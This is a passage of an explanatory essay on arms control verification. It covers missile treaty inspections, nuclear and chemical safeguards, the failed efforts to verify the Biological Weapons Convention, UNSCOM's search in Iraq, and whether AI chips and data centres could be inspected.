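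The statistical evidence is weaker than the case histories. Only two cases fall in the easiest category, and Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves, already knowing the outcomes. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because its verification problems left it flawed. That is reasonable as a claim about verification, but it means that states can sign agreements in the dead zone even though they cannot check compliance.

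Their classification of biotechnology is also open to question. They treat it as a niche technology until the molecular biology revolution began in 1953, and as a ubiquitous one since. But they also observe that both chemical and biological weapons belong to small specialised units, while the civilian industries behind them reach into much of the economy. Chemistry escapes the dead zone because its military role is narrow, and by that test biology might escape too. The two properties alone may therefore not explain why the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors but the biological weapons treaty doesn't.

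### Counting missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 set the simplest possible limit, zero, on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all of theirs, nearly 2,700 in total. Each side's inspectors visited the other's bases, watched the destruction and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory. According to Vaynman and Volpe, officials on both sides worried that inspectors would also study other weapons. The treaty therefore limited inspections to a fixed period, which ended in 2001. After that, each country relied on its own intelligence.

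*No Losers*, Perkovich's essay on reviving arms control, recounts how Russia later cheated by deploying a missile the treaty banned. American intelligence found the missile without inspectors, and the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014. This did not save the treaty, which the United States left in 2019.

START, signed in 1991, limited long-range weapons instead of abolishing them, so inspectors had to count what remained. They checked that a site held the declared items and no others, and size rules limited which containers and structures they had to inspect. They could also look for secret assembly of mobile missiles, but only at facilities on a list both sides had agreed on, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group. Each side had to rely on satellites and spies to find a factory missing from the list.

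New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Each side could make ten "Type One" inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight "Type Two" inspections at sites with only non-deployed ones. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifying number, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

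START had allowed 28 inspections a year, so critics complained about the drop to 18. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, replied that inspectors had only 35 Russian sites to cover, compared with 70 in four countries under START. It quoted Admiral Mullen, then the highest-ranking American officer, as saying that this meant almost twice as many inspections per facility. By the raw figures, inspections per site rose from 0.40 to 0.51, an increase of about 29 per cent. Mullen's claim holds if each Type One inspection counts as two, because one such inspection covered what had previously taken two visits.

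New START's inspection annex describes Type One inspections in detail. Within an hour of the inspectors naming a base, the host had to stop moving missiles and bombers out, along with any closed vehicle or covered object large enough to hide one. It also had to stop fitting or removing warheads. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the host prepared its front section so that they could count the warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

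Sometimes the host would say that an object on the missile was not a warhead at all. It could then prove this with a neutron detector, since the plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons:

1. The host's escorts measure the natural background twice, at least 50 metres from the missile, and average the results. If the average is above 450 counts, they normally have to find a quieter spot.
2. They take the square root of the average, multiply it by four and add the result to the average. A background of 100 counts gives a threshold of 100 + 4 × 10 = 140.
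3. The inspectors choose a point on the object, and the escorts take two readings there.
4. If the average reading is no higher than the threshold, both sides accept that the object is not nuclear. If it is higher, the inspectors record that in their report.

The margin in the second step allows for chance variation in radiation counts. With a background of 100, a harmless object would fail far less than once in a thousand tests. The test therefore largely avoids the false alarms that Coe and Vaynman left out of their model. The two governments also still had to decide what a high reading meant, so it did not automatically establish guilt.

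The host kept control of almost everything else. It could put up shields to block neutrons from the real warheads, or move those warheads out of sight while the inspectors watched or sealed the exits. If the inspectors wanted a photograph of something suspicious, the host took it with its own camera, from an angle both sides had agreed on. The inspectors' equipment included tape measures, magnetic compasses and ten flashlights, and the host could impound any item that might have another use.

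These rules worked because the two sides had agreed on a few narrow questions for inspectors to answer. An inspector needed to know how many warheads a missile carried, but not how the warheads worked.

### How the missile inspections ended

The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed them. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in inspections and data exchanges. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that his conditions for returning were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that Britain and France join the talks. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections.

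The United States could still monitor Russia's warheads to some extent after losing its inspectors. In January 2025 the State Department said that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but it had high confidence that there had been no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. According to the NTI, a nuclear security organisation, the United States said in three consecutive annual reports that it could not confirm Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. One would expect inspectors to matter most for this limit, because a satellite can photograph a silo but cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

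In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* he apparently made no formal reply before the deadline. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump called that day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Twelve days later a senior State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, denied that the two countries had a "gentlemen's agreement" to keep the old limits, RFE/RL reported.

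American officials now want China to take part too. China refuses, saying its arsenal is much smaller. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they gave no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Vaynman and Volpe's scheme cannot explain any of this, and they do not claim that technology is the only factor. Long-range missiles were as easy to identify in 2026 as in 2011, and inspecting them revealed no more than before. A verified treaty was still technically possible, but the governments no longer agreed on one.

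### Accounting for nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards deal with a harder problem than missile inspections did. Missile inspectors counted objects everyone knew were weapons, but the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which did not ban such plants, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check that their nuclear material stayed in peaceful use.

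The inspectors' basic method is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 900 and ships out 880. It should have 120 left. If the inspectors find only 112, 8 kilograms are missing, which is roughly what the agency assumes a country would need for a first bomb.

Measurement error makes this harder in a large plant. If 8,000 kilograms pass through in a year and the measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. So inspectors also put seals on containers and install cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

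Routine inspections cover only agreed points in a plant, and the host government can reject individual inspectors. The Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997, gives inspectors wider access but still lets the host protect commercial secrets and information that would help others build a bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that countries accepted this much intrusion because nuclear technology is so isolated. Even a complete tour of a reactor would not show an enemy where the army keeps its tanks. In 1967 West German officials complained that the Soviets might use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but did not mention any wider military danger. They also thought inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, and so give it less reason to attack.

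The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good example of openness improving safety, but only a partial precedent for agreements between rivals. It does not require the nuclear powers to accept the inspections it requires of other members, and both superpowers strongly backed it because they wanted to stop other countries getting the bomb. A neutral agency carries out the inspections, which reduces the fear of spying but does not remove it.

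Bookkeeping works only for material that inspectors know about. Iraq was a member in good standing in the 1980s while it ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site as the facilities inspectors visited. The IAEA wrote the Additional Protocol largely in response.

In 2026 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards still covered most of the world's countries, but Iran was a serious gap. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That November the IAEA reported that it could no longer account for Iran's stock of enriched uranium. The declaration in Shenzhen a year later promised dialogue on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and did not mention the American conflict with Iran.

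### Inspecting the chemical industry

Of the verified agreements, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 faces the problem most like that of biology. Its members promise never to make or keep chemical weapons, but many of the ingredients have ordinary uses in plastics, pesticides or medicines. The convention therefore sorts the most worrying chemicals into lists, with the strictest rules for those that have few peaceful uses. Companies report what they make above certain quantities, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit a sample of the plants. The inspectors check the equipment and records against what the company reported, and look for signs of banned chemicals.

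The destruction of the chemical weapons themselves was easier to verify. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitored their destruction. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023.

The negotiators created the challenge inspection for undeclared sites. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop a request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host can limit what the inspectors see through managed access, for instance by covering equipment, putting away papers or letting them pick only some of the rooms to enter. If it shuts them out of an area, it must make every reasonable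 effort to show in another way that nothing illegal is there.

Chemical companies had pressed for such limits to protect their trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the technology's unusual combination of a narrow military role and use throughout the civilian economy.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, although there was plenty of suspicion. Perkovich, for example, writes that Russia has used chemical weapons in assassinations, in breach of the convention. A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal how it learned about a site. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host has had time to clean up, the accuser is embarrassed and the suspect looks innocent. The accuser might also face a challenge in return.

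The power to demand a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, since a state cannot be sure that nobody will ever use it. But that effect is hard to test, and challenge inspections are not a proven way to find hidden weapons. Experience under the convention, which remained in force in 2026, had shown that inspectors could oversee the destruction of declared stocks and visit ordinary factories without ruining the industry.

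### Where would an AI data centre fit?

A large AI data centre is easy to see, but it is hard to tell from outside what it is used for. An American official described a similar problem with nuclear plants in 1967, saying that intelligence could often find them but that what went on inside was "usually impossible to determine without inspection".

A data centre, then, resembles a uranium plant in distinguishability but not in integration. One building may serve banks, hospitals, software companies and the armed forces, and the machines an inspector would want to examine may hold its most valuable secrets. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings to tell whether it was military or civilian, and governments would fear that even a little information might expose other weapons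 or commercial products.

Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about missiles. The list of 24 technologies leaves out components such as microprocessors and the means of producing weapons. They say that most of the excluded technologies would fall in the dead zone, and that no international agreement limits them. But they add that states had little to gain from limiting them. The lack of past agreements is therefore weak evidence about whether states could verify a limit on AI chips if they badly wanted one.

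The prediction also depends on what the agreement forbids. Under a ban on "military AI", inspectors would have to examine code to work out what each system was for. They would not have to judge purpose under a limit on the number of chips in a building or on the compute used to train a single model. Similarly, the Non-Proliferation Treaty left enrichment legal and had inspectors account for the material. Counting chips would still require inspections, and checking a training run might mean handling secret code, but inspectors would have narrower questions to answer.

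States could also make AI easier to inspect, as the superpowers did by accident with their missiles when they moved them into silos. If a government kept its largest training runs in separate buildings, away from military networks and ordinary customers, an inspector would see less that had nothing to do with the agreement. This would cost money, because companies like to move work between machines as demand changes. The training methods would still need protection, and a rival might want those more than anything else in the building.

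Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate what they do with AI instead of what they build, because others can observe a harmful act without entering a laboratory. They acknowledge that a state can then respond only after the damage is done. Responding late may be tolerable for a small cyberattack, but it would be little help if the first visible violation gave one side a decisive advantage.

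## Why does the ban on biological weapons have no inspectors?

The Biological Weapons Convention was the only agreement that Vaynman and Volpe found in their dead zone, and its negotiators reached it by leaving out inspections. Governments have since tried to add them, and the obstacle has changed over time. In 1972 inspecting for biological weapons hardly seemed worthwhile. In 2001 the United States decided that inspectors would learn too much about everyone else without learning enough about cheats. Since 2022 the members have argued about whether new rules should be binding and have barely begun to discuss what inspectors would do.

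### A weapon that nobody seemed to need

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries keep them. In the 1960s diplomats in Geneva were trying to ban the weapons themselves, and the Soviet Union wanted one treaty for both kinds. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately. Few generals relied on biological weapons, but armies had used poison gas on a large scale. Some still kept it to deter gas attacks and would not give it up without strict inspections.

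Biology can serve both peaceful and military purposes, and British officials accepted from the start that nobody could verify a ban in the usual way. Their draft treaty of July 1969 instead called for the UN Secretary-General to investigate if a country complained that it had been attacked with biological weapons.

That November President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, without waiting for other countries. Germs act slowly, drift with the wind and may infect the attacker's own side, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons are also cheap, so their spread to other countries would mostly help those that could not afford nuclear weapons. Since the United States had already given up its biological weapons, it lost little more by signing a treaty that the Soviet Union might break.

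The Soviet government, which still refused to admit foreign inspectors, accepted a separate biological treaty in March 1971. In August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts, and negotiators dropped the British plan for investigations. Under the final text, a member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union, like the other four permanent members, could veto an investigation.

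In Coe and Vaynman's model, a ban can hold without monitoring if a state that cheated would gain very little from the weapon. American officials believed roughly this about biological weapons. But for the ban to hold, the Soviet government had to believe it too, and it had to remain true as biology advanced. Within about a year of the treaty's signing, researchers in California were splicing genes from one organism into another.

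### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From the mid-1970s much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that ran supposedly civilian institutes and factories. Its scientists developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, while some of its sites made real medicines, which gave them cover. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

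Two explanations are commonly given for why the Soviet biological weapons program grew. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about having ended their own program. If that assumption drove the growth, it was an example of the security dilemma, and letting Soviet inspectors into the old American weapons laboratories might have eased it. But leading Soviet biologists had also told the government that molecular biology could produce much better weapons. If this persuaded Soviet leaders, inspections in America would have made no difference.

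On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the outbreak publicly in March 1980, during the first of the convention's review conferences, which take place roughly every five years. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible.

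In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then led a team to the city and worked out where the victims had been on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military compound, and farm animals had died in villages further along the same line. The team estimated that the escaped spores could have weighed less than a gram.

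For 13 years the American government had satellite pictures and reports from émigrés but could not prove what had happened. No member of the treaty took the case to the Security Council. Foreign doctors with access to the hospitals could probably have settled the question much sooner, because two local pathologists had kept tissue samples that showed victims had inhaled the spores.

Sverdlovsk is a strong argument for letting outsiders investigate a suspicious outbreak, but a weaker one for routine laboratory inspections, because Biopreparat had an innocent explanation for much of its equipment. Western governments began to understand the size of the programme only after one of its institute directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Inspections in Iraq and Russia during the 1990s tested whether visitors could find biological weapons work on their own.

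### Declarations that nobody checks

In 1986 the convention's members agreed on confidence-building measures to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Every member would send the others a yearly report on its highest-security laboratories and any unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they extended the report to cover vaccine factories, relevant laws, biodefence programmes (research on protecting people from biological attack) and any past weapons programme since 1946. Russia used its report in 1992 to acknowledge the Soviet weapons programme, though British and American officials thought its account incomplete.

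For most of the scheme's history fewer than half the members took part. Participation has since risen to record levels, with 106 declarations in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 117 by 9 December 2025, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), by the analyst Richard Guthrie. The 2025 figure represents about 62 per cent of the convention's 189 members. A few of the other 72 may have had something to hide, but Bhutan's delegation said in 2025 that the main obstacle was a lack of resources, not of political will. Japan has encouraged countries to begin with whichever forms they can manage.

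More detailed declarations would be more useful, but fewer countries might complete them. Governments also disagree about what to add. Russia wants members to report military biological work they carry out in other countries, and it brought a formal complaint against the United States on this subject in 2022.

The larger weakness is that no international body checks whether the declarations are true. The Soviet Union submitted them from 1987 while Biopreparat was still developing weapons. CBW Events reports that members broadly agree the declarations are not detailed enough to judge compliance. The declarations do give other governments something to compare with their own intelligence, and filling them in makes ministries find out what their own country's laboratories are doing.

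### Twenty-one possible measures

The review conference of 1991 also asked a group of government experts whether verification was scientifically and technically possible. The group, known as VEREX, studied 21 measures in 1992 and 1993. Some, such as satellite photography, declarations and surveys of scientific publications, did not require a site visit. For others, inspectors would have to be on site to examine equipment, interview staff, audit records or take samples.

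Inspectors could not simply account for living organisms the way they account for nuclear material, because organisms reproduce and die. If bacteria have enough food and divide every 30 minutes, they double 20 times in ten hours, turning one milligram into about a kilogram. A state that was cheating could destroy the kilogram before inspectors arrived and keep the milligram, which a vaccine laboratory might hold anyway.

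The experts therefore considered combinations of measures. If a factory declared that it made cattle vaccine, for example, inspectors could compare the capacity of its fermenters with the amount of vaccine it sold. They could also ask why it needed a machine that mills dried bacteria into a fine powder, and test the equipment for organisms missing from the records. Each finding might have an innocent explanation, but several together would be harder to explain.

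In September 1993 VEREX concluded that some of the measures would help to strengthen the convention, but it did not claim that inspectors could prove a country innocent. CBW Events notes that nobody has thoroughly examined the technical side of the problem since. VEREX's assessment predates the first complete genome of a bacterium, which scientists published in 1995.

### What the 2001 protocol would have required

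Negotiations on a legally binding protocol to the convention began in 1995. The chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a complete text of about 200 pages in the spring of 2001. It had four main parts:

1. **Declarations.** Each member would have to report its biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories and vaccine plants every year, along with certain other sites that worked with dangerous organisms or had large fermenters.
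2. **Visits.** Staff from a new international organisation would visit declared sites chosen at random. The host would have about two weeks' notice and would decide how much the visitors saw.
3. **Clarification.** If a declaration looked wrong, or a site seemed to be missing from it, other members could ask for an explanation and propose a visit.
4. **Investigations.** A member that suspected a violation could request an investigation of an outbreak or of a particular site, whether declared or not. The organisation's executive council would have a say in whether it went ahead, and the host could use managed access.

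The random visits were meant to encourage accurate declarations, and visitors would not have searched for weapons. A case like Sverdlovsk would have required an investigation rather than a random visit.

The treaty was still unfinished when it failed, and several governments were in dispute over it. Iran, China and others wanted a group of mostly Western countries to end their coordinated export controls on biological equipment, and the group refused. Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who was in Geneva for the last stages of the talks and chairs the current ones, has recalled that members still disagreed on many fundamental issues. But most delegations were willing to keep working from Tóth's text.

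### Why the United States said no

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. He gave three main reasons, and supporters of the protocol had an answer to each.

The first objection was that the protocol would catch few cheats. Thousands of ordinary sites could produce biological agents, and members would declare only a small share of them. A cheat could work at an undeclared site, or clean up a declared one before a visit. Inspectors who found nothing might give other countries false confidence. Supporters, including Britain and other European allies, replied that the protocol would be worthwhile even if it didn't catch every cheat. A country would have to keep its weapons programme out of the best-equipped declared plants, or maintain a cover story there. Members would also gain a way to investigate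 their suspicions, which the convention lacked.

Mahley also said that the protocol would put American biodefence at risk. A list of the diseases a country is preparing for suggests which ones it is not. The British Admiralty had a similar worry about its stocks in 1932. Supporters of the protocol pointed out that the United States already described its biodefence programme in its yearly declarations and would control what visitors saw.

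They also argued that secrecy about biodefence creates suspicion. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could make biological agents, and had planned to produce a more dangerous strain of anthrax. Officials said the work was defensive. But the United States had not declared the projects, and it would probably have seen similar work in a rival country as evidence of a weapons programme.

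The last objection was that inspections could expose company secrets. A drug company's most valuable possession may be a strain of microbe and the exact conditions in which it grows, and anyone who leaves with a living sample can grow more of it. Supporters replied that chemical companies already accepted inspections under a stricter treaty, and that several countries had held practice visits at working biological plants. The comparison with chemicals is imperfect, because a chemical sample does not copy itself, but under the protocol the host could refuse to give samples during a random visit.

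These objections conflicted because of the transparency–security trade-off. The visits were weak partly because the United States and its drug industry had pressed for limits on them, to protect the secrets that Mahley was worried about. Stronger visits might have found more, but they would also have put more of those secrets at risk.

Mahley was probably right that a careful cheat could have evaded the random visits. His case against the investigations was weaker, because they did not depend on a cheat declaring the right site. The American government proposed stronger national laws and other voluntary steps instead. These could help a country stop its own criminals, but would not show whether its government was cheating.

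The negotiators worked by consensus, so one refusal was enough to end the talks. That December the United States asked the review conference to cancel the group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year without agreement. When members met again in 2002, they agreed only to hold annual discussions. The decision that created the current talks, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), leaves the old mandate formally in place.

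### The working group of 2022

The Ninth Review Conference returned to verification in December 2022, after a gap of 21 years, by creating a working group open to all members. The group had 15 days a year for its main discussions from 2023 to 2026, with encouragement to finish by the end of 2025. It also had to decide everything by consensus. Its seven topics were:

- cooperation on peaceful biology
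- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national laws and other steps to carry out the convention
- help for countries that suffer a biological attack
- organisation and money

The conference also asked the group to design two permanent bodies, one to advise members on science and one to organise technical assistance.

The agenda was this broad because the convention is also a bargain about technology. In Article X, its members promised the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Some countries regard sanctions and refused export licences as breaches of that promise, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves what is safe to sell. Neither side wants to make its main concession first, so progress on one topic often depends on progress on another.

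Members also disagree about whether verification has to be legally binding. In a November 2025 policy paper, China called for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. Russia and Iran have also long wanted to return to negotiations on a binding agreement. Supporters of this position argue that a country with something to hide will not volunteer for a check it can refuse, and they worry that voluntary schemes would become an excuse for never negotiating anything stronger.

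Other members accept that a serious system needs a binding core, but think that some voluntary measures could begin sooner and show what works. Under peer review, for example, a country invites foreign experts to look at how it carries out the convention. The BWC Working Group tried to satisfy both camps in its draft of October 2025. The draft proposed an online platform where countries could share what they learned from voluntary exercises, and stated that such exercises were no substitute for verification.

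The same disagreement arose over timing. During 2024 many countries wanted to hold a special conference the next year and set up the two permanent bodies without waiting for agreement on the rest of the group's mandate. Russia blocked this near the end of the December session, based on a different interpretation of the mandate. In response, 39 countries, including the United States, Japan, France and Germany, set out their own interpretation in writing. Iran argued that the group should treat all parts of its mandate equally, which would make it harder to adopt any of them early.

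The American position has been less clear. *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, a statement reposted by EIN Presswire, welcomed the new group in 2022 as a step forward. In September 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the convention. But according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the American delegation tried in February 2026 to limit future talks on verification to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Many delegations objected. Some pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions, such as the ban on helping anyone else to acquire the weapons. Others wanted to verify the promises about technology as well.

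### What blocked agreement in 2025

In December 2025 the group had five days to agree on a 29-page draft. It reached the top of page 21, with about half the text agreed. Russia spoke more often than any other delegation. Guthrie, who was watching, could not tell whether the Russians wanted a better text or were stalling. Iran kept proposing amendments that no other country supported. Meyer, the chairman, began rejecting any amendment with only one supporter, but he could not use that rule to adopt the final report.

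Countries other than Russia and Iran also stood in the way of agreement. Canada and Sweden had instructions to accept only voluntary contributions to the new assistance fund, while South Africa said that its financial rules made a fixed contribution easier to pay. The United States refused to endorse guidelines for scientists, named after the Chinese city of Tianjin, that it had supported in 2022. Members also disagreed about whether the new bodies should need consensus for every decision. CBW Events points out that the countries arguing most strongly for consensus included those that had recently used the rule to block others.

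The annual meeting of all members followed on 15 December and closed the same day, because Russia objected for the third year running to the rules on how observers could take part.

### The sessions of 2026

The group met again from 9 to 13 February 2026 and adopted only a procedural report. By the end, members had agreed on about 75 per cent of the draft, up from roughly 60 per cent on the first day. They all wanted the next review conference to create another working group on compliance and verification, but could not agree on what it should cover or how to describe the "possible legally-binding measures" it might consider.

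The session of 17 to 21 August began badly because several delegations rejected wording they had already accepted in private. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the United States again raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and that India wanted any verification to treat all members equally. Meyer set aside the three hardest subjects: sanctions, the use of consensus, and the powers of the annual meeting. Small groups then made some progress on the rest. Members agreed on the whole section on confidence-building and transparency, and a group led by the Netherlands settled most of the list of subjects for the future talks on verification.

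By the last afternoon members had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, but the group was further from success than that figure suggests. Any country could withdraw its consent if the whole report failed, and much of the remaining text concerned old disputes about sanctions and consensus. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Meyer compared the talks to climbing in the Himalayas, where the last steps are the hardest. The group again adopted only a procedural report.

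Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned on his last day in Geneva that without an agreement in December the whole process could collapse. The working group's tenth session, the last under its mandate, was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's meeting page, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The annual meeting, scheduled for 14 to 16 December, was then to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027.

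Even complete success would not produce inspectors soon. The proposed group on verification would meet for about 20 days a year, at an estimated cost of $600,000, and would start by studying the options. Guthrie expects proper negotiations only after the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, and thinks a new organisation would take a decade or more to set up once they began. On that timetable, the first inspectors would start work in the 2040s.

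## What did inspectors find when they looked for biological weapons?

The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors, but foreign teams searched for biological weapons in Iraq and Russia during the 1990s. Neither search convinced outsiders that the weapons were gone. Iraq had just lost a war and had to let United Nations inspectors go almost anywhere. In Russia, American and British visitors went only where the government allowed.

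### The inspectors' powers in Iraq

In April 1991, after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687. It required Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq would declare everything it had, inspectors would check the declarations, and Iraq would then destroy the banned items under supervision. The resolution made the lifting of sanctions depend on Iraq's compliance. As the Arms Control Association points out, it also put the burden of proof on Iraq.

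The Council gave the work on biological weapons to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). Its inspectors could choose to inspect sites that Iraq had not declared, interview scientists and demand documents. New START's inspectors had much less freedom, and had to ask the host country to take photographs for them.

Another resolution, in October 1991, added long-term monitoring to make sure Iraq did not rebuild its weapons programmes. Iraq refused to accept it until November 1993. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, Iraqi leaders believed that sanctions would last as long as inspectors stayed. In 1994 a team toured 30 biological sites to check Iraq's declarations and list the equipment. CBW Events records that UNSCOM had never visited many of these sites.

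### The missing growth material

Iraq denied until July 1995 that it had ever had a banned biological programme, according to UNSCOM's final report, which the UN circulated as *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). Inspectors got Iraq to abandon this denial largely by tracing its imports.

Laboratories grow bacteria in nutrients called growth media, and hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections. Growth media do not multiply as bacteria do, so whatever Iraq had bought should either have been in storage or have left some trace of its use.

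In autumn 1994 UNSCOM tried to account for the growth media and equipment that Iraq had acquired. It concluded that Iraq's biological declarations were "fundamentally wrong", according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* puts imports of growth media before 1991 at 42 tonnes, of which monitors found 22 tonnes unused, leaving 20 tonnes to explain. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) put the unexplained amount at 17 tonnes.

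Iraqi officials said that the growth media and the paperwork had been destroyed in the uprisings that followed the war. UN officials called this "a joke", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Concealing Biological Arms Effort, U.N. Says*. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, an account of the inspections, says Iraq had bought far more media than its claimed medical use required and had forged documents to hide the real purpose. By March 1995 at least two members of the Security Council were pressing to lift the trade sanctions, but this evidence persuaded them that Iraq was concealing a major programme.

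On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted running an offensive programme, but it still denied having put anything into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a senior figure in the weapons programmes, fled the country. Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents and admitted that it had filled biological weapons and deployed them.

Coe and Vaynman credit the discovery of most of the biological programme to this defection. But accounting had already shown that the programme existed. Iraq first admitted to it more than a month before the defection, because it could not explain the growth media. The defection then revealed how far the programme had gone.

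The method worked because Iraq had bought its growth media abroad. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), Iraq decided during the 1990s to develop its own. The group found no direct evidence that Iraq had used the domestic media for weapons, but inspectors have no import records to trace when a country makes its own supplies.

### Why the accounts never balanced

The documents of August 1995 showed that Iraq had misled the inspectors for four years. UNSCOM had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council. Most of those conclusions had relied on taking Iraq's declarations at face value. From then on, UNSCOM wanted a document or a physical remnant to support each claim.

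This worked well for missiles. Iraq had imported 819 long-range missiles, and the supplier gave the inspectors serial numbers. Iraq's records of missiles used in wars and tests, together with those it destroyed under supervision, accounted for 734. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed the other 85 in 1991. Inspectors dug up the remains and identified engines from 83 of them, leaving two missiles unaccounted for.

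Inspectors had no reliable starting figure for Iraq's biological weapons. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed the weapons and the records in 1991, and it reconstructed its production figures from memory and guesswork. Some of its numbers changed whenever new evidence appeared. It first declared that 166 bombs had held biological agents, then reduced this to 157 after producing a diary that recorded the destruction of 157 bombs. The diary did not make clear that these were biological bombs.

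Iraq also declared that five of its 25 biological missile warheads had contained one agent. When laboratories found traces of that agent on the remains of at least seven warheads, Iraqi officials suggested that the true number was 16. They offered no documents to support the new figure either.

Interviews were of limited help. In 1995 Iraqi scientists, workers and a veterinary surgeon described a series of bomb trials in detail. Iraq included the trials in its 1996 declaration but later said they had never happened. UNSCOM found the denial very hard to believe because the accounts were so specific, but had no records that could settle the matter.

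In August 1998 Iraq demanded that the inspectors either show that it still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, because Iraq controlled access to the most important information and the Security Council had required Iraq to disclose it. The refusal was reasonable, since Iraq had often claimed that documents did not exist and then produced them. But if Iraq really had burned the records in 1991, telling the truth could no longer prove that it had disarmed.

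### From the last inspections to the invasion

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. A successor body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), resumed inspections on 27 November 2002. It used UNSCOM's list of unresolved questions as one of its starting points.

American intelligence agencies had also used those questions. A section of a 2004 US Senate report, *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, quotes an assessment that cited UNSCOM's estimate that Iraq might have made two to four times as much of some agents as it admitted. But the difference between what a country declared and what it could have made shows only how much is unknown. The missing material might have been in a bunker, or Iraq might have destroyed it or never made it.

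Coe and Vaynman report that American agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, and that these conclusions rested almost entirely on assumption. Iraq had previously hidden its programmes so well that analysts did not expect to see direct evidence.

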